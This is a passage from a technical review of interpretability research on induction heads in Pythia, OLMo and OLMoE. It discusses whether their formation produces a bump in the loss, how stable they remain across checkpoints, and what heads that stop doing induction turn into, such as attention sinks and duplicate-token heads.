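The one-layer models had the same learning-rate warm-up but no bump, so warm-up alone can't produce one, though it may affect when the bump comes and how steep it is. One-layer models with the one-place shift built in did go through the phase change. Induction heads also don't need a rising learning rate to form. In the runs that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with several seeds, the heads formed after warm-up had ended.

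Another setting, weight decay, pulls the weights towards zero during training. In the small models, it dropped at about 5 billion tokens, well after the phase change. The drop caused a slight deviation at the same point in every loss curve, so scheduled changes can evidently affect the loss.

The two largest models, with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, switched to larger batches at some point after 2.15 billion tokens, possibly within the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window of the phase change. Larger batches make the updates less noisy, which can lower the loss, so a bump in these models' loss would be hard to interpret. The four smaller full-scale models kept the same batch size, so larger batches can't explain why their in-context learning scores jumped.

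The shared order of the training text is a less likely cause. The phase change also appeared in the models trained only on books, and an unusual stretch of text should also have affected the one-layer models, but they had no bump.

Olsson and colleagues also raise a possibility that is harder to rule out, which is that during the phase change a model may be learning more generally how to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then be one of several new circuits lowering the loss at the same time. The altered one-layer transformers are evidence against this in small models, because they gained in-context learning without a second layer to combine with. But large models have many more heads and could form circuits that small ones have no room for. Without ablations at that scale, nobody can say how much of a bump in a large model would come from induction heads.

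### What do Pythia's checkpoints show?

Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000 are about a factor of two apart, so they have the same problem as the full-scale snapshots above. A bump between steps 512 and 1,000 would show up only if the loss fell more than 1.9 times as far as it did between steps 256 and 512. A bump of 0.3 nats could easily be too small to meet that condition.

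We can't infer the size of a bump in the training loss from Li's measurements on repeated random sequences, because induction helps prediction much more on such sequences than on ordinary text.

*PolyPythias* is a better test of the effect of text order, because each of its new runs used different starting weights and a different order of training data. Across all 50 runs, including the original ones, the models start to improve on multiple-choice benchmarks at around step 1,000. Simple classifiers also start to get better at reading grammar and meaning from the models' internal states at around the same step.

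Agreement between runs also peaks around step 1,000. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, reaches about 0.7 and then settles at about 0.5 by step 10,000. The researchers suspect that agreement peaks early because all the runs choose the same wrong answers at first.

They point out that step 1,000 is close to when Olsson and colleagues reported induction heads forming. Their benchmark tests can't make the match very precise, because they used consecutive checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000. The runs also share a learning-rate schedule whose warm-up ends at about step 2,000. The size of the shift in internal representations between checkpoints roughly follows that schedule and peaks when the warm-up ends. Comparing different seeds therefore helps rule out the text, but not the warm-up, as the cause of these changes.

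*PolyPythias* also sorts the checkpoints into five states according to statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance. If the phase change reorganised the whole network, the first change of state might be expected to coincide with it. The text puts that change at around step 1,000, but the average dates in the results are later:

| Model size | Average step of the first change of state |
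|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 |
| 410M | 18,000, with a very wide spread |

These states don't seem to correspond specifically to the formation of induction heads, which happens in Pythia models of different sizes at nearly the same point in training.

The paper uses its training-loss curves mainly to identify loss spikes (sudden rises in the loss) in two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs. Spikes are different from the bump. They affect individual runs, and one of the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained also had one.

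### What else is the model learning at the time?

The average loss falls for many reasons while induction heads form. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of over 1,400 language-model checkpoints with those of n-gram models, which predict a word from only the n − 1 words before it. Over training, the language models' predictions first came to resemble those based only on how common each word is, then those based on one preceding word, then two, and so on up to four. As they matched the predictions of the longer n-gram models better, they matched those of the shorter ones less well.

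The order was the same in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that have no attention heads of the usual kind. Michaelov and colleagues trained small models of all three types on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onwards the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. Much of what a language model learns early evidently doesn't depend on induction heads.

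This test would not measure most of what induction heads do. It uses words in single sentences and excludes any sentence with a capitalised word after the first, so it contains hardly any repeated names. The architectures could still differ greatly late in a long text despite the high correlation.

With so much going on, a sudden change can leave the average loss smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that models learn many things in sudden jumps, which add up to a smooth curve because they come at different times. To find the jumps, they split the loss by example and by direction in the space of the model's weights. To a first approximation, the part of the change in loss on one example that comes from one direction is:

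(slope of the loss on that example in that direction) × (distance the weights moved in that direction)

They add a correction for curvature, then group examples whose losses change at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits only by their position in the answer. The finer split also separated the examples that required carrying a digit.

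*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a similar case in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. When the researchers suppressed an attention pattern related to syntax, the model learned to use contexts of different lengths in a series of sudden steps, while its validation loss fell smoothly. So a smooth loss curve from a large model would not show that its induction heads formed gradually.

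### What measurement would show a bump?

The simplest evidence would be the training log of a large run, if it recorded the loss at least every 50 steps or so through the phase change. For losses measured Δ steps apart:

speed-up at step t = (L(t) − L(t + Δ)) − (L(t − Δ) − L(t))

A bump is a stretch where this exceeds zero by more than the noise. In Pythia, the noise should be manageable. If the average loss per sequence had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over a batch of 1,024 sequences would have a standard error of 0.5 / √1,024, or about 0.016 nats. Averaging over neighbouring steps would reduce the noise further.

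Without a log, someone could retrain Pythia from step 256 to step 2,000, save a checkpoint every 50 steps (about 35 in total) and measure the loss of each on a fixed set of texts. To connect a bump with induction, they would also have to separate the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pair from the loss on all other tokens. If induction heads cause the bump, it should be concentrated in the first group and grow with position in the text, and a one-layer model trained on the same batches shouldn't have it. Another run with a much shorter warm-up would show how much of the bump's shape comes from the learning rate.

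The 160-million-parameter Pythia-style models that Michaelov and colleagues trained are an easier place to start. Each run has 73 public checkpoints over 4,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch. In the runs by Aoyama and colleagues with the same batch size and context length, induction heads began to form at about step 800, so the phase change should fall well within this range. The Mamba and RWKV runs could serve as a comparison because they saw the same text at the same steps, although they may learn to copy by other means. A bump in these models would be a result about small models only, and answering the question for large ones would still require a log or a rerun.

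## Do the same heads keep doing induction?

Some heads keep doing induction. In OLMo 1B, the first induction head kept doing it, and other heads began doing it too. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, however, several of the strongest early induction heads later lost most of their attention to the induction target, while other heads gained it. This evidence comes mainly from Xu and involves only a handful of heads in each model. Tigges and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the heads that perform a task can change during training, but the changes they describe involve other kinds of heads.

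### How did Tigges and colleagues track circuits?

Tigges and colleagues treated a model as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and the MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately), and its edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a small set of edges that can do most of a task without the rest of the model. They looked for circuits for four tasks:

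- completing the "John and Mary" sentence from earlier with the right name
- choosing "he" or "she" to match an earlier name
- completing a war's final year with a number later than its first year
- matching a verb to its subject

Each prompt had a corrupted partner that calls for a different answer, such as the "John and Mary" sentence with Mary giving the drink. An edge matters if the model's answer changes when that edge carries information from the corrupted prompt. Testing edges one at a time would have taken too long over so many checkpoints, so the researchers estimated all the effects together from gradients. They then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked edges, up to 5% of the total, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other edge carried corrupted information.

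They repeated this search at each checkpoint, so heads could enter or leave the circuit. But the method finds only the heads a particular task needs, so it would miss a strong induction head that the task didn't use.

### Which heads changed in Pythia 160M?

For the 160-million-parameter Pythia, Tigges and colleagues plotted up to five heads of each kind over the whole of training. They describe two changes:

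- L4H6 began to act as a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion.
- L5H9, the main successor head (which raises "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11H0 gained it.

The plot also covers induction heads, but the paper doesn't describe any induction head losing its function or replacing another. Its general statement that heads often lose their function and others take over therefore comes without a specific example from induction.

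L4H6 still had a role after it stopped acting as a name mover. In Tigges and colleagues' diagram of the finished model's circuit for the "John and Mary" task, it is one of three induction heads, along with L4H11 and L5H0. To test whether a head is a name mover, they pass a name through the head's weights and the readout, and check whether that name ends up among the top five predictions. This measures copying, which induction heads also do. L4H6 may therefore have attended like an induction head for most of training and lost only its ability to copy names directly. The induction heads in this circuit pass information to later heads, so they don't have to raise the right name's score themselves.

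A second study of the same finished model, Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), produced a different list of induction heads, L5H0 and L8H2. Removing those two lowered accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.7% to 0.05%. Tigges and colleagues classify L8H2 as a name mover, so only L5H0 is on both lists of induction heads, a Jaccard overlap of 1/4.

Both lists could be right, because one covers heads the model uses for a particular sentence task and the other covers heads that stood out on random tokens. But comparing an early list from one study with a late list from another could easily suggest turnover where there was none.

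### Are circuits steadier in larger models?

Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each circuit's set of nodes overlapped with its sets at earlier checkpoints. Across models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the overlap tended to be higher and steadier in larger models. It fluctuated most in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training.

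These results are weak evidence about induction heads because the nodes include MLPs. The pronoun and verb tasks depend mostly on MLPs, so the late change in the pronoun circuit may have little to do with attention heads. In the other tasks, MLPs that stay in the circuit can hide changes among the heads. Suppose a circuit has 12 MLPs and 10 heads, and five of the heads are replaced by others while the MLPs stay the same. The overlap is 17/27, or 0.63, but among the heads alone it is only 5/15, or 0.33.

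Part of the steadiness of larger models may also be arithmetic. Their circuits contain more nodes, so each change has a smaller effect. Replacing one node lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.82 in a ten-node circuit, but only to 0.98 in a hundred-node circuit. Larger circuits can also overlap more by chance. If two random circuits each contain a share f of the model's nodes, their expected overlap is about:

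chance overlap = f / (2 − f)

Two circuits chosen at random would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11 if each contained a fifth of the nodes, and about 0.33 if each contained half. Tigges and colleagues don't report a chance level, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference in similarity between small and large models comes from heads keeping the same role.

The main comparison also gives the most weight to recent checkpoints, which makes slow replacement hard to see. If a 50-node circuit replaced one node at every checkpoint, each circuit would have an overlap of 0.96 with the one before, but all the original nodes could be gone after 50 checkpoints.

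Comparing earlier circuits with the final one detects such drift better. Tigges and colleagues found that the overlap rose over training but fluctuated as nodes entered and left. The curve was smoother when they compared weighted edges instead, so many of the nodes that came and went were probably minor parts of the circuit. These measurements are good evidence that task circuits change after they first form, but they don't show how many induction heads were among the changes.

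### What did Xu find by screening every head?

Xu applied the same direct test for induction to every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at each sampled checkpoint. A head passed if its induction selectivity was at least 50. Xu then compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end.

Tracing the final induction heads back through training can show when they formed, but it can't find heads that did induction early and later stopped.

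The Jaccard overlap between the first and final sets was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Xu doesn't list the size of each first set, but it follows from these overlaps, the sizes of the final sets and what the paper reports about individual heads:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the first set | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Heads in the final set | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| In both | 2 | 1 | 2 |
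| Dropped out | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Joined | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Jaccard overlap | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Highest overlap possible with sets of these sizes | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The numbers for Pythia and OLMoE are consistent with the rest of the paper. In Pythia, at least five heads passed the threshold at the first checkpoint, and Xu later removes three that had dropped out. In OLMoE, at least five heads passed early, and three named heads fell below the threshold.

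Similar overlaps therefore came from different changes. Pythia and OLMoE each lost three of their five early heads and gained others. OLMo kept its one early head and added two more, so its overlap is evidence that the circuit grew rather than that one head replaced another.

The overlap in Pythia is also far greater than expected by chance. If the five early heads had been chosen at random from the model's 128, the probability that they included two or more of the three final heads would have been only about 0.4%. Although most of Pythia's early induction heads didn't pass the final test, early induction heads are much more likely than other heads to be induction heads at the end.

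### What happened to individual heads?

The histories of individual heads are more informative than the overlaps. This table gives the selectivities that Xu reports, with approximate shares of attention calculated from them:

| Model and head | Selectivity at the first set | Selectivity at the end | Attention to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia L4H4 | 172 | 182 | 40% → 42% |
| Pythia L5H7 | 164 | About 50 | 39% → 16% |
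| Pythia L7H0 | Below 50 | 113 | Below 16% → 31% |
| OLMoE L7H15 | 165 | 3 | 39% → 1% |
| OLMoE L6H1 | 156 | 1 | 38% → 0.4% |
| OLMoE L10H2 | 59 | 20 | 19% → 7% |
| OLMoE L9H8 | 25 | 165 | 9% → 39% |
| OLMo L12H8 | 1 | 56 | 0.4% → 18% |

In Pythia, L4H4 and L5H7 were almost equally strong at 6.3 billion tokens. L4H4 stayed at about the same level for the rest of training, while L5H7 fell to about the threshold. L7H1, which is also in the final set, must have passed the threshold early too, because two of the three final heads did and L7H0 was the exception.

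L7H0 joined much later. Xu first finds all three final heads together at 80 billion tokens, and the previous checkpoint is at 21 billion, so L7H0 seems to have crossed the threshold between 7% and 27% of the way through training, long after the phase change.

OLMoE shows the clearest exchange of heads. L7H15 and L6H1 were its two most selective induction heads at 20 billion tokens, but both had almost stopped attending to the target by the end of training. L9H8's attention to the target rose from less than a tenth to nearly two fifths. The four final induction heads did not all pass together until 1,677 billion tokens, a third of the way through training.

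In OLMo, L12H8 began with no preference for the induction target and passed the induction test only at the last sampled checkpoint, after 3,048 billion tokens. Its preference could still have been rising when training ended.

OLMo may also have had a temporary induction head. Xu reports at least three heads above the threshold at 23 billion tokens, but the three final heads are not all above it at the same time until the end. At least one of the heads above it at 23 billion tokens must therefore have been a different head that later fell below. This is compatible with the statement that none of OLMo's heads dropped out if that statement concerns only the first set, because comparing the first and last sets can't detect a head that joins and leaves between them.

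OLMo's starting point is also uncertain because Xu gives conflicting dates for it. The reported overlap of 1/3 fits a first set taken at 2 billion tokens, when one of the final heads passed, but not one taken at 10 billion, when two did. With two, the overlap would be at least 2/3 if no head dropped out.

### How can recall be two thirds and overlap one third?

In Pythia, both of Xu's figures come from the same heads.

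At 6.3 billion tokens, five heads passed: L4H4, L7H1, L5H7 and two others that later dropped out. The final set was L4H4, L7H1 and L7H0.

recall = 2 shared heads ÷ 3 final heads = 0.67

overlap = 2 shared heads ÷ 6 different heads = 0.33

If 20 more early heads had passed and later disappeared, recall would still be 0.67, but the overlap would be 2/26, or 0.08.

A third measure would be the share of early induction heads that still pass at the end, which is 2/5 in Pythia, 2/5 in OLMoE and 1/1 in OLMo. This addresses the question more directly than the other two measures, but it is based on only 11 early heads in total.

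The measures matter because a researcher might use an early checkpoint to find the induction heads of a finished model. At 6.3 billion tokens, the screen would already have found most of Pythia's final induction heads. But three of the five heads it picked would have been wrong, including L5H7, which then looked nearly as good as L4H4.

### How much depends on the threshold?

The overlaps depend on a few heads close to the threshold. Pythia's L5H7 ended with a selectivity of about 50, just missing the final set. If it had stayed slightly above 50, Pythia would have had three shared heads out of six and an overlap of 0.50. OLMo's L12H8 passed with a selectivity of only 56. If it had ended slightly below 50, OLMo's overlap would also have been 0.50.

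Xu repeated the comparison with thresholds from 30 to 100. The first and final sets differed at every threshold, with overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5.

L5H7 kept doing induction, but more weakly. Its attention to the target fell by more than half, to about 50, which was too low to pass a strict test but still far above the noise floor of about 2.

The same may apply to Pythia's other two dropouts. In the companion paper, Xu found that the finished Pythia 1B has six heads with a selectivity of at least 30: the three in the final set and three that attend to both the induction target and the first token. The latter three could be Pythia's three dropouts, which had all shifted attention to the first token by the end. If so, some other heads must also have lost strength, because otherwise the overlap at a threshold of 30 would have been well above the reported maximum of 0.5.

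For OLMoE, the threshold matters much less. L7H15 and L6H1 fell from over 150 to 3 or below, so they count as early induction heads that dropped out at any threshold between 30 and 100. L9H8 failed all of these thresholds at the beginning and passed them at the end. OLMoE is therefore the strongest evidence that the main induction heads can change during pretraining.

The companion paper also tested how many heads each finished model needs. Xu removed all the heads above a given threshold and counted how often the model still predicted the right token in 2,000 synthetic sequences:

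| Model | Heads removed | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 (selectivity of at least 50) | 81 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | 6 (at least 30) | 81 | 1 |
| Pythia 1B | 11 (at least 10) | 81 | 0 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 (at least 100) | 20 | 1 |
| OLMoE | 4 (at least 30 or 50) | 96 | 0 |

The three heads in Pythia's final set are enough to account for most of the effect, so a threshold of 50 isn't unreasonable. OLMo depends mainly on L2H11 and L4H12. Once those two were removed, removing more heads, including L12H8, made no further measurable difference. L12H8's late arrival therefore changes the overlap but doesn't show that OLMo's induction came to depend on it. But the test started with only 20 correct answers, so it could easily miss a small contribution.

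### Could the turnover be measurement noise?

If selectivity varied randomly from checkpoint to checkpoint, heads near the threshold would seem to join and leave the set constantly. Xu also applied the same method to attention sinks, which provides a check on this. Between the first and final sets, the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. No sink dropped out at any threshold in any model.

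The screen therefore doesn't automatically produce turnover. This check isn't perfect, since sinks could be so strong that ordinary fluctuations would never take them below the threshold. But noise is also unlikely to explain a fall in a head's attention to the target from 39% to 1%.

Other kinds of heads changed too, mainly in OLMoE. At a threshold of 50, the number of OLMoE heads attending mostly to the current token rose from 37 to 44. Of these heads, 22 dropped out, 29 joined and 15 were in both sets, giving an overlap of 15/66, or 0.23, which is lower than for induction heads. Heads that attend to the current or previous token changed much less in Pythia and OLMo, so OLMoE seems less stable in general.

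OLMoE's expert sub-networks might make its heads less stable, but one such model isn't enough evidence to tell. Training length alone doesn't explain the differences, since OLMo was trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia and kept its first induction head.

### Did Xu start early enough?

Pythia 1B had a strong induction head at step 1,000, but Xu takes its first set of heads from step 3,000. Some of the original heads may have stopped doing induction by then. It is also possible that L5H7 became strong only after step 1,000.

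The gap is bigger for OLMoE, and nobody can tell from its public weights whether L7H15 and L6H1 were the first heads to do induction or replaced earlier ones. For Pythia, researchers could find out by listing the heads that pass at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Xu included step 1,000 in the noise-floor test but didn't name the heads in the results.

The same test suggests that the set of weaker induction heads also changes late in training. The number of heads above the noise floor fell from 43 at step 80,000 to 33 at the end, so at least ten dropped below it, though a slight rise in the floor could account for some of them. These responses are very faint, and a head crossing the floor matters much less than the decline of L5H7.

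### Would ordinary text give the same answer?

All the head histories come from tests on random tokens, but a head could respond less to these while still doing induction on real text. For example, it might start to respond only when the repeated words make sense in context. Xu would count such a head as having dropped out.

The companion paper provides some evidence that the synthetic test finds heads that matter for real text. Xu removed the four final induction heads from the finished OLMoE and tested its predictions of words that had appeared earlier in the same web text. This affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. Removing the induction heads from the 410-million-parameter Pythia also worsened its predictions of repeated words.

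This shows that heads that pass the synthetic test at the end of training also matter for real text, but not that heads that fail it have stopped doing induction on real text. Checking this would require measuring L5H7, L7H15 and L6H1 on repeated phrases in ordinary documents, both early and late in training. Xu has not run the real-text test at intermediate checkpoints.

Each model also comes from a single training run. Some strong induction heads stopped doing induction in two of the three runs, which shows that this can happen but not how often it does in general. Xu expects runs to differ in which heads start or stop doing induction.

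### Have later studies found the same thing?

No later study repeats Xu's full comparison on another model, but several provide related evidence. The result closest to a counterexample is in the companion paper. Xu followed a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model that had trained for 17,600 steps on one collection of web text and then continued for 8,000 steps on another. The same five heads (L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8 and L8H10) passed the induction test at the start and end of the second stage, an overlap of 1.00, and their selectivities stayed roughly constant.

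This is further evidence against measurement noise, but it doesn't contradict the turnover in Pythia, because the comparison began when the model was already well trained and it covered much less text. Xu reports that the second stage used about 0.5 billion tokens. If its steps were as large as those in the first stage, which used a 10-billion-token dataset, the total would have been closer to 4.5 billion. Either figure is small compared with the 294 billion tokens between Pythia's first and final sets.

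Tigges and colleagues note that in earlier studies of small models trained on at most 50 million tokens, components appeared constant once formed. Turnover may become visible only in longer training runs.

The previous-token heads that supply information to induction heads can evidently keep their function for nearly the whole of a long run. The main ones in Li's two finished Pythia models were already strong at step 1,000. In the 410-million-parameter model, Xu independently identified the same head, L5H2, as by far the strongest previous-token head. Nobody has shown both this stability and induction-head turnover in the same model, because Li's models are smaller than the one in which L5H7 declined.

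In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues studied a model that gains layers during training. It starts with four layers and grows to 36 by repeatedly copying a block of four, including the weights. After each copy, the old and new layers train separately. They traced the final model's strongest induction heads back through these copies and found that most descended from heads that were already strong induction heads early in training.

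This shows that early induction heads can have a lasting influence, but that is different from the same head keeping the job. One early head can have several descendants in different layers, and a new head can start out doing induction because it is a copy. The tracing starts from the final heads, so, like Xu's recall figure, it can't show how many early induction heads, or copies of them, later lost the behaviour.

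In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful with any list of heads that depends on a threshold. They counted a set of components as sufficient if replacing its outputs with those from a different prompt made the model give that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. In one small recurrent network, the model solved the task about equally well at two checkpoints, but the smallest sufficient set shrank from four units to three between them, only because the best set of three had crossed the 90% threshold.

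They also applied the method to ten training runs of a language model and found that networks with comparable accuracy needed one, two or at least three attention heads for the same task. These counts are the size of the smallest set of heads, so they don't show that induction heads replace one another. They do mean that a slight change in a score can change which heads belong to a small circuit, and that a model that performs well at two checkpoints may not rely on the same number of heads at both.

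## What becomes of heads that stop doing induction?

Heads that stop doing induction have mostly become attention sinks or switched to a related function. In Pythia 1B, the three heads that stopped doing induction attended more to the first token, and by the end of training the model did induction just as well without them. In OLMoE, two early induction heads became duplicate-token heads, and the model still needs at least one of them for induction. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in Pythia had started as induction heads.

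### Does the model still need them?

Selectivity doesn't show whether the model depends on a head, so Xu also removed groups of heads and counted how often the model still ranked B first after the second A. Xu did this when induction heads first appeared and again at the end of training. Testing at both points is useful because removing a head from a finished model only shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

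At the final checkpoint, Xu compared each result with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers, using four to eight random draws:

z = (change from removing the chosen heads − average change from removing random heads) ÷ standard deviation of the random changes

The changes below are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model | Heads removed | Change at formation | Change at the end | z at the end |
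|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The three that dropped out | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B | The three final induction heads | Not reported | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE | The three that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 | Negative |
| OLMoE | Late joiners | −1.7 | −4.3 | Negative |
| OLMoE | L6H1 alone | Not reported | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE | L10H2 alone | Not reported | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | L3H15 alone (never an induction head) | Not reported | −3.2 | −5.6 |

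The two columns of changes are on different scales. The finished Pythia 1B gets only 81 of the 2,000 test sequences right (4.1%) and OLMoE gets 96 (4.8%), so removing heads can't lower their accuracy by more than that. Both models must have got more than 10% right at formation, because removing a few heads lowered their accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

An accuracy of 4% is low but far above chance. B is one of 9,900 possible tokens, so guessing would give an average of about 0.2 correct answers across the 2,000 sequences. Removing Pythia's three final induction heads eliminates nearly all the correct answers, so the test can detect heads that matter a lot.

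The removal test could still miss a small contribution. The z of −2.9 for those three heads implies that random removals changed accuracy by around one point, a quarter of the finished model's total accuracy. Accuracy also changes only when B moves into or out of first place, so it doesn't reflect other changes in B's probability. Measuring the loss on B would be more sensitive.

### Heads that became attention sinks

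Induction heads can attend mainly to the first token when the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the context. An induction head could therefore become an attention-sink head by doing this more and more, even when the current token has appeared before.

By the end of training, Pythia's three dropouts gave about 25% to 42% of their attention to the first token (a selectivity of 83 to 184). One of them, L5H7, still gave about 16% of its attention to the induction target. Removing all three did not reduce accuracy, so the model did not depend on whatever induction L5H7 still did in this test.

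OLMoE's L10H2 went further, reaching a first-token selectivity of 585, with about 70% of its attention on the first token. Removing it lowered the score by only 0.3 points, or about six correct answers. But L10H2 was a fairly weak induction head to begin with and may never have mattered much. Xu doesn't report the effect of removing it alone at formation.

Many other heads became sinks during the same period. This table gives the share of all heads that Xu classified as sinks, with a selectivity threshold of at least 30. The figure for Pythia at 21 billion tokens comes from adding up Xu's counts for each layer.

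| Tokens seen (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.9% | | |
| 20 to 23 | 29.7% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 80 | 46.1% | | |
| 104 to 117 | | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 | | 70.3% | |
| 300 | 57.8% (end) | | |
| 419 | | | 50.8% |
| 838 | | | 69.9% |
| 1,350 to 1,677 | | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| 3,048 to 3,355 | | 80.9% (end) | 74.2% |
| 5,117 | | | 75.8% (end) |

Pythia's three dropouts all became sinks, but 74 of the 96 heads from layer 4 upwards are sinks in the finished model. If the dropouts were in those layers and were as likely to become sinks as the other heads there, all three would do so about 46% of the time (0.77³). These results therefore don't show that losing induction makes a head more likely to become a sink.

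A head can count as a sink and still do induction. All eight heads in layer 4 of the finished Pythia 1B are sinks by Xu's count, including L4H4, its strongest induction head. L4H4 divides its attention mainly between the first token and the induction target. The heads that stopped doing induction, by contrast, have little attention left for the target.

Sinks never formed in the first two layers of any of the three models. They appeared first in the middle and later layers and then spread. In OLMoE, layer 2 had no sink until 2,516 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the middle layers took. Xu suggests that doing nothing is useful to a head only once earlier layers have mixed information from several positions, but hasn't developed or tested this idea.

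Xu describes the growth of sinks as sudden in OLMo and gradual in the other two models, but OLMo's growth looks sudden mainly because the checkpoints are spaced on a logarithmic scale. The share in OLMo rose from 7.4% to 70.3% somewhere between two checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's entire training run. This is an average of 0.4 percentage points per billion tokens, compared with 1.3 in Pythia between 6 and 21 billion tokens. Xu also mentions a sink in OLMo at 10 billion tokens, which conflicts with the reported count of zero up to 52 billion.

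Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to OLMoE's expert sub-networks because both models were trained on the same web text, a collection called DCLM. This argument holds only if their training data matched, which would need checking against Ai2's documentation. Even if it did, there is only one run of each model, so it is safer to read each column of the table separately.

### Heads that became duplicate-token heads

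OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads, L6H1 and L7H15, became duplicate-token heads rather than sinks. In a sequence A B ... A, both moved their attention from B to the first A. L6H1's induction selectivity fell from 156 to 1, while its duplicate-token selectivity reached 226, with about 47% of its attention on the first A. L7H15 ended with a duplicate-token selectivity of 150 and about 37% of its attention there.

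L6H1 has completely lost the behaviour by the induction test, but removing it alone lowers the finished model's score by 3.1 points, a loss of about 62 of its 96 correct answers. L3H15 is an even clearer case because it was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and its induction selectivity never rose above 1. Removing it lowers the score by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.48 for random heads in the same layer. Allowing for the small number of random draws, a difference this large would occur by chance about 0.1% to 1.5% of the time.

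A duplicate-token head can't find B by itself. Text is processed from left to right, so the model's vector at the first A contains no information about the token that came next. If L6H1 helps the model predict B, it must do so through other heads.

Xu explains this by describing the detection of an earlier occurrence as one step of induction. But the basic circuit doesn't need a separate head for that step, because the induction head does the matching itself. OLMoE may have added a duplicate-token head to the basic circuit. That head could signal that the current token has occurred before, so that a later induction head attends to the match instead of the first token. It could also copy the identity of A into the current position, which would strengthen the later head's query.

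The heads' positions allow this kind of help. OLMoE's four final induction heads are in layers 5, 7, 9 and 12, so L3H15 comes before all of them and L6H1 before the last three. Xu's ablation method would detect such help, because it lets later heads respond to the missing output, but it can't show which later heads were affected. To find out, someone would have to block only the connection from L6H1 to a later induction head's queries and check whether that head still attends to B.

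The results for groups of heads also fit this explanation. OLMoE loses 4.0 points when the three dropouts are removed and 4.3 when the late joiners are removed. These losses add up to 8.3 points, far more than the 4.8 it has to lose, so many of the same answers must depend on both groups. This would happen if one group feeds the other, but also if both add to B's score and neither adds enough on its own to put B first.

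*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also includes other kinds of heads in the induction circuit. In its small two-layer model, the circuit has two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token. Testing only for attention to B would find just the two induction heads.

A screen based on attention therefore finds the heads that perform the last step of induction but can miss the heads that step depends on, including previous-token heads such as L5H2 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia. L6H1 still contributed to induction when it dropped out of Xu's list, but in a different role.

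Removing every head in turn, whatever its attention pattern, would find such cases. OLMoE has 256 heads, so with 2,000 test sequences this would take about half a million runs of the model per checkpoint. Removing heads one at a time would still miss those that the model can do without individually but not as a group.

The evidence for this outcome comes from a single model. Xu saw no induction head become a duplicate-token head in Pythia, and no head in OLMo clearly stopped doing induction. Xu also doesn't report the effect of removing L7H15 alone, so L6H1 is the only former induction head known to have kept its importance in this way. The ablations cover only two checkpoints, so we can't tell whether the model relied on L6H1 throughout the change or temporarily stopped relying on it.

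### Heads that became function-vector heads

A few examples in a prompt can show a model what task to do. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a good model continues with "slow". Some heads, called function-vector heads, produce an output that summarises the task, which here is giving the opposite of a word. Adding that output to a different prompt can make the model do the same task.

Yin and Steinhardt measured how strongly each head does this. They first averaged the head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and put the average output back in:

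function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the head's average output put in − probability without it

A score of 0.1 means the head alone raises the probability of the right answer by ten percentage points. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt.

In three Pythia models of different sizes, the top function-vector heads scored roughly 0.02 to 0.1, and the top induction heads scored roughly 0.35 to 0.45 on the induction test. These induction scores may look lower than the prefix-matching scores in other studies because Yin and Steinhardt divide by the head's total attention. If this total covers both copies of the repeated sequence, even a perfect induction head would score only about 0.5.

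To check that these heads carry information about the task, they also summed the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the result a third of the way through the model while it read a shuffled prompt. This restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in every model except the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia.

#### When did they change?

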